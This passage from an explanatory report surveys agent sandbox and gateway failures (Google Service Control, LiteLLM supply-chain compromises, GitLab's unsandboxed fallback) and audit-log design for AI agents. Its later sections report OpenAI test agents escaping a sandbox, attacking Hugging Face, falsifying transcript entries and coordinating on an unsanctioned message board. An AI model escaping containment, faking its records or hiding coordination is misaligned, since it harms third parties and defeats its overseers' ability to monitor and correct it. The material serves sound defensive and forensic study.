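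Google says the code didn't handle the error and lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. The regional copies were also less independent than their layout suggested. Google had released the code gradually but not the policy data, so a single faulty entry could stop all of them together.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new check everywhere, using a switch they had built in advance. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, citing Google's preliminary findings, also reports that Google recovered by bypassing the check. In one large region, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, more downtime than 99.9% availability allows in three months. Google's status page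 was also down, so the first public report appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that, according to Google, the failure didn't directly affect existing streams and infrastructure. A similar failure would disrupt more running work on an agent platform, because its agents need the control plane for every model call.

Google promised to copy policy data gradually, put new code behind flags, and add random delays so that restarting programs don't all query the database together. Copying agent permissions gradually would make revoking them slower. One solution would be to send revocations through a fast, simple route and test all other rule changes on a few gateways first.

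Google also plans to divide Service Control into modules that fail open. This makes sense for quotas, because the likely result is that some customers exceed their limits for an hour or two. Failing open would be much riskier for authorisation, and Google doesn't specify which checks will do so.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets programs call many model providers through one interface. Like Browser Use's control plane, the gateway can hold the real API keys so that its clients don't need them. A break-in at the gateway therefore exposes the keys for every provider it serves, as the security firm NetSPI explains in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*.

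On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. The next day, Schaumann (2026) reported the theft code and a backdoor to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

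The attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their software for security problems. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses in how the project built its releases. All the build steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing new versions, and the project hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, so it ran one that attackers had already compromised. The scanner didn't need the publishing passwords but could read them, much as generated code can read an agent's keys when everything runs on one machine.

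The gateway's official container image was not affected, because it pins its dependencies and didn't include the malicious packages. People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI without choosing a version were at risk, including some who got it indirectly through agent frameworks or MCP servers. The incident shows that the chance of a break-in at a central service depends partly on the security of its suppliers and their suppliers. Dividing the keys among ten gateways limits the damage if break-ins are independent, but it would give little protection if all ten installed the same malicious version.

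LiteLLM's developers responded by separating tests, security scans and publishing into different environments. They also began signing releases and using short-lived publishing credentials and fixed versions of outside tools. The first release from the new system came out on 30 March.

These measures didn't prevent a second compromise. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October the project's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version. This time it went to the container registries as well as PyPI, so using an official image was no longer a reliable defence. The signature didn't help, because it showed only that the file came from LiteLLM's release system. Earlier versions were safe, which is a reason to wait before upgrading.

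An operator can also restrict the gateway's own network access. Limiting its connections to its model providers and database would probably have blocked the upload of stolen keys in March.

### Gateway faults without an attacker

LiteLLM's collection of incident reports also covers more ordinary failures. These four are from 2026:

| Month | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| February | The gateway's list of known models was out of date | For about three hours, it refused requests for a new model from customers with permission to use it |
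| March | Some custom safety checks caused the gateway to log secret request headers | API keys appeared in plain text in logs |
| April | The gateway froze, typically for 30–120 seconds, while reconnecting to an unresponsive database | Kubernetes treated the gateway as dead and killed it |
| September | A record of failed model calls roughly doubled in size with each retry while a data store was unreachable | One process reached 61 gigabytes, and one customer had thousands of failed requests |

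In April and September, the gateway turned a problem in another service into a larger outage. Extra copies of the gateway would have had the same bug.

The March fault shows that keys can still be exposed after they are moved out of the sandbox. The gateway kept them away from generated code but copied some into logs and monitoring tools that other employees could read. The incident report lists the duration as unknown.

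### GitLab's unprotected fallback

GitLab's agents can run tasks, called flows, on a customer's build machines. A program from Anthropic creates a sandbox that limits the files a flow can use and the websites it can contact. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if that program is missing or lacks the operating-system rights it needs, the flow runs without a sandbox by default and the job log shows a warning.

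The administrator's network rules then don't apply, so the agent can reach anything the build machine can. GitLab chose this default so that flows would keep working. It reports no incidents caused by the default, but the risk is easy to overlook because a developer whose fix arrives as expected has little reason to open the job log and find the warning.

Administrators can now select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. Individual projects can't turn it off. But the job only checks that the sandbox command exists, and a project that uses its own container image or set-up script controls which program that command runs. GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects.

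According to GitLab's *Security considerations*, the set-up script runs outside the sandbox with the access tokens of whoever started the flow. Someone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore run commands with a colleague's rights, which makes the flow another confused deputy.

GitLab recommends a firewall on the build machine, or an equivalent network rule for the jobs. This limit would apply even if the sandbox did not start, and the project would not control it. OpenAI's second network layer is based on the same reasoning. Neither measure would make an approved website safe. GitLab warns that data could leave through the sites on its optional list of well over 100 recommended sites, which include file storage and code hosting.

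### What case reports can't show

These reports show how a shared service can fail but not how often, because none of them includes the number of similar services that ran without trouble over the same period. The scale of a single incident doesn't provide that number either. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), puts the scale of the March compromise at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but doesn't establish how many of them lost a key.

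OpenAI's case is also unusual because the company was testing hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they used the harness and instructions from OpenAI's consumer product. An agent that fixes discount codes is therefore much less likely to behave this way. InfoQ reports, however, that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems from outside companies' test environments. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions another OpenAI model that, before its release, escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

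Detection can depend on luck. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that a developer noticed the March version of LiteLLM because a bug in the malicious code used up all the memory on his computer. Better-written code might have gone unnoticed for longer. The length of the exposure is also uncertain. LiteLLM's developers say PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times almost three hours apart.

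Public reports rarely include attacks that the design stops. OpenAI describes one from 9 July, when an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect directly to the internet and the outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory. If it had stopped after the block, OpenAI would probably have had no reason to publish the attempt.

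## What audit records show and miss

Investigators could describe the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in detail because some records survived. A control plane should make such records easier to keep, since it already carries the agent's model calls and many of its outside requests. But a log covers only what passes through the point where it is recorded, and even a short script does things that no single log captures.

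### One script, three records

Suppose the discount agent runs a script, `summary.py`, that opens `customers.csv`, compresses the contents and uploads the result to a file-storage site the shop has approved. Three records could cover this: the gateway's log, the session log, and a record of system events, which lists the files that programs in the sandbox open, the programs they start and the connections they make.

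| | Gateway log | Session log | System events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's request | No | Yes | No |
| Command that starts the script | Only if tool calls go through the gateway | Yes | Yes |
| The script's code | No | Only if the model wrote or opened it | No, only that a program opened `summary.py` |
| Reading `customers.csv` | No | Only if the script prints something about it | Yes |
| Compression | No | No | No, because it happens in memory |
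| Upload | Site, time and size, plus the compressed data if the gateway decrypts and stores traffic | Only if the script prints something about it | Network address and amount of data |

None of these alone shows that customer data left the shop. Together they make it likely, but the script might have read the customer file only to count the rows and then uploaded the total. An auditor could find out by decompressing the upload, if the gateway kept a copy. If the script had encrypted the data with a key that existed only in its memory, the auditor couldn't read the copy.

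The gateway log also omits anything that doesn't pass through the gateway. Browser Use's sandboxes, for example, upload files directly to storage. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent programs that were connected to a gateway but still had their own shell, file and web tools. The model carried out the sensitive action with these built-in tools, so the gateway had nothing to log. For a similar reason, Strands Box's event history omits files that the user grants directly.

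A longer audit log may still be insufficient. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concludes that whether a record is sufficient depends on the question it's used to answer, and that later analysis can't recover what the system never recorded.

### Linking the conversation to the machine

Two research tools are designed to link the agent's conversation to its system events. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads messages between the agent and the model on the agent's own machine, before encryption and after decryption, and collects system events from the kernel. It matches them by checking which program started which, whether an action followed a model response within 100–500 milliseconds, and whether the same file name or address appears in both. In one test, a planted instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool condensed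 521 events into 37, and a second model flagged the actions in them as not fitting the agent's task. Tracing slowed three ordinary coding jobs by 2.9% on average.

This matching fails if the action happens much later. Suppose the agent creates a scheduled job that uploads the customer file every night. The operating system's scheduler starts the job, perhaps long after the agent has exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by labeling each exchange with the model. A program that acts on the exchange carries the label and passes it to every file it writes, and any program that later opens one of those files picks it up. In a case study, the researchers traced a scheduled job's network connection back to the request that had created the job. They tested only two such cases, though, and haven't measured how often the labels connect unrelated actions or miss real connections.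 The tool added 4.5% to 8.0% to completion times.

Both tools assume that the agent loop and its commands run on one machine. In Anthropic's layout the loop runs elsewhere, so a tracer in the sandbox would record system events but not the conversation. In Browser Use's layout the loop and its commands both run inside the microVM, but a host can't normally observe system calls to a guest's kernel. The tracer would have to run inside the microVM too, where code that took over the kernel could turn it off. Containers have an advantage because the host can trace them from outside.

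### Making a record hard to falsify

LogAct logs each action before it runs to support recovery. This also helps auditors, because the entry survives if the sandbox crashes partway through the action. The log should be append-only and stored where the agent lacks permission to change it. NVIDIA's Sentry design goes further by monitoring agents from separate hardware, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

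Hash chaining makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. Each new hash in the chain covers the latest entry, *e*, and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If someone changes a refund amount in entry 40 of 100, hash 40 changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who kept a copy of hash 100 will notice. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes, so another party has to hold a copy of a recent hash.

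In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish one hash for every 100 events on a public blockchain, which cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. Recording each event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so a task with 200 tool calls would take about 10 milliseconds longer. They recommend a blockchain only for disputes between parties who haven't agreed on someone to trust. Within one company, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

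If a log's hashes form a tree, an auditor can use a short list of them to prove that an entry belongs to the log, without needing the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

Hash chains can't reveal an event that never reached the log or show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. An attacker who has taken over the recorder can therefore add false entries to a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that a harness kept about itself. The hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

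### Checking a claim against several records

Zhao uses an invented company to show how separate records work together. The company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, Zhao limits it to emails with attachments sent in one month, names the exact version of the approval policy, and decides in advance which records will count as evidence and what would disprove the claim. The three records are the agent's own log, an authorisation server's log of approvals, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries.

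| Email | What the records show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | All three agree on the recipient and the attachment, and a person approved both | It followed the policy |
| B | The agent logged a click in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | It broke the policy |
| C | The agent's log names no approval, and the company has lost the server's log for that hour | Nobody can tell |
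| D | The gateway delivered an email that isn't in the agent's signed log, from an account that others may also use | Nobody can tell who sent it |

Email B alone disproves the company's claim. Confirming the claim would require knowing that any violation would have appeared in the records. Zhao proves that if an agent could break the policy without changing any independent record, no sound method can confirm that it didn't, because the evidence would be the same either way.

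This is a good argument for a central gateway, which can write a record that the agent doesn't control. But the log can support the claim only if every email has to go through the gateway, so an auditor needs complete mediation as much as the operator does.

### Who acted, and for whom?

A useful audit entry identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. Biometric Update reports that IBM's identity system for agents can record the person as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". In Kodathala's gateway, users sign each message with their own key, and the agent's program must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to every tool call. An auditor can then trace a refund, for example, to a specific employee's message.

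The log would still name the employee if the agent had obeyed text planted by a stranger. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, therefore sorts actions into four groups: those the user directly ordered, those the agent inferred from an unclear order, those the agent started itself, and those investigators can't classify.

When agents share a credential, audit records cannot even show which agent took an action, as happened with the messages in OpenAI's Artifactory. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research took 100 random messages and searched agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over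 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Transcripts can therefore recover some of the missing links between messages and agents, but separate credentials would have been far simpler.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took between 9 and 13 July 2026, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The main evidence came from outside the company's own systems, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had worked from a sandbox that belonged to a customer of another company. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched the commands with records from its own API, containers and data-processing machines. Without those logs, it would have had mainly its own records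 to work from.

The actions were unevenly spread, with 7,677 on 11 July alone, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most failed, Fortune (2026) reports, so analysts also had to separate the few that mattered from thousands of failed attempts.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the logs and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. Its analysts first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider. Some of the evidence was encoded. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets the attackers had taken, and analysts found the rest after working out the encoding,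 noze notes.

These logs could not show who the attacker was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this as a general problem, because the affected service has records of the actions and network traffic, while the evidence about the model and its operator is elsewhere. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

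The reason for the attack was also uncertain. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to its test. METR's investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked. The action logs showed clearly what happened but less clearly who did it and why, and nobody knows how many actions left no trace.

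### False and missing entries at OpenAI

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because container resets had wiped recent history. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.

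At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Some agents had found a way to make it appear that one command had run when a different one had. The investigators found only small tests of this, but couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

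If an agent controls the software that receives commands, the harness's record of a command doesn't prove that it ran. This weakens one advantage of a harness outside the sandbox. System events collected from outside the sandbox could reveal differences between what the harness recorded and what ran.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents and used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits in six days. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data in a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because their analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. Clearly structured logs would make some of this work easier. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked up the decisions of safety checks, only 1.3% of plain text search results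 were relevant, while a search of structured entries returned only relevant ones.

### Evidence that disappears with the sandbox

Disposable sandboxes often disappear before anyone suspects a problem. Many of DeepSeek's sandboxes last only minutes, but OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only a week after it ended.

Deleting a sandbox destroys everything that hasn't been copied out of it, including temporary files and encryption keys in memory. If `summary.py` encrypted the customer file before uploading it, a snapshot of the sandbox's memory might be the only way to find out what it sent.

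System events should therefore leave the sandbox as they happen. If the sandbox sends them in batches, a crash can destroy the last batch, which may contain the evidence of what caused it. Snapshots take too much space to keep for every sandbox. If each of DeepSeek's 3 million daily sandboxes exported one megabyte of events, the company would store three terabytes a day. Two-gigabyte snapshots would take six petabytes a day. A reasonable compromise is to export events from every sandbox, but to delay a sandbox's deletion and take a snapshot of it only after an alert.

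### What a central record exposes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent's activity log can contain prompts, web pages, tool results and the model's reasoning, and so may include personal and other sensitive information. If the discount agent prints the customer file while looking for a bug, every customer's details enter the session log. They remain there after the sandbox is gone, even after the shop deletes a customer from its database. This can make the central record as attractive to attackers as the credential vault.

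Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting agent incidents, recommends that operators save it, though it acknowledges the conflict with storage costs and data protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and model providers' contracts may not allow customers to log it. In the OpenAI investigation, the reasoning changed the explanation of the attack, which is a strong argument for keeping it where an agent could do serious harm. For routine work such as fixing discount codes, the commands and results are probably enough.

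Encryption can limit who reads the record. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the main log holds only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time, while the contents are stored separately with a different key for each event. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the contents of the rest. Kodathala uses a similar separation so that an operator can erase a customer's data without breaking the hash chain. The remaining hash may still reveal the erased data if it is predictable. Anyone who suspects that an entry contained a particular email address could hash that address and check for a match, unless the system had added a secret value to the data before hashing it.

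### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how an organisation uses it or what product it is part of. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while one that fixes discount codes probably wouldn't.

| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system itself | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
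| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or put it on the market | Keep the automatic logs under their control |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the automatic logs under their control |

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require organisations to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

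The duty to keep logs depends on who controls them, so a company that moves the control plane to its own servers may take on that duty. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore have the required logs and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

### Recorded but not noticed in time

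Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's systems had by then held evidence of the board for two weeks. OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or how significant the communication between agents was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

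Hugging Face had a similar problem over a shorter period. Several of its security systems produced alerts, but none raised the severity enough for staff to see the full extent of the attack, according to noze. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

OpenAI now has models check agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The company says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The response to alerts was also a problem, because staff had let the test continue after the June alert. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the agents if they can't establish within 30 minutes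 that a serious alert is false.
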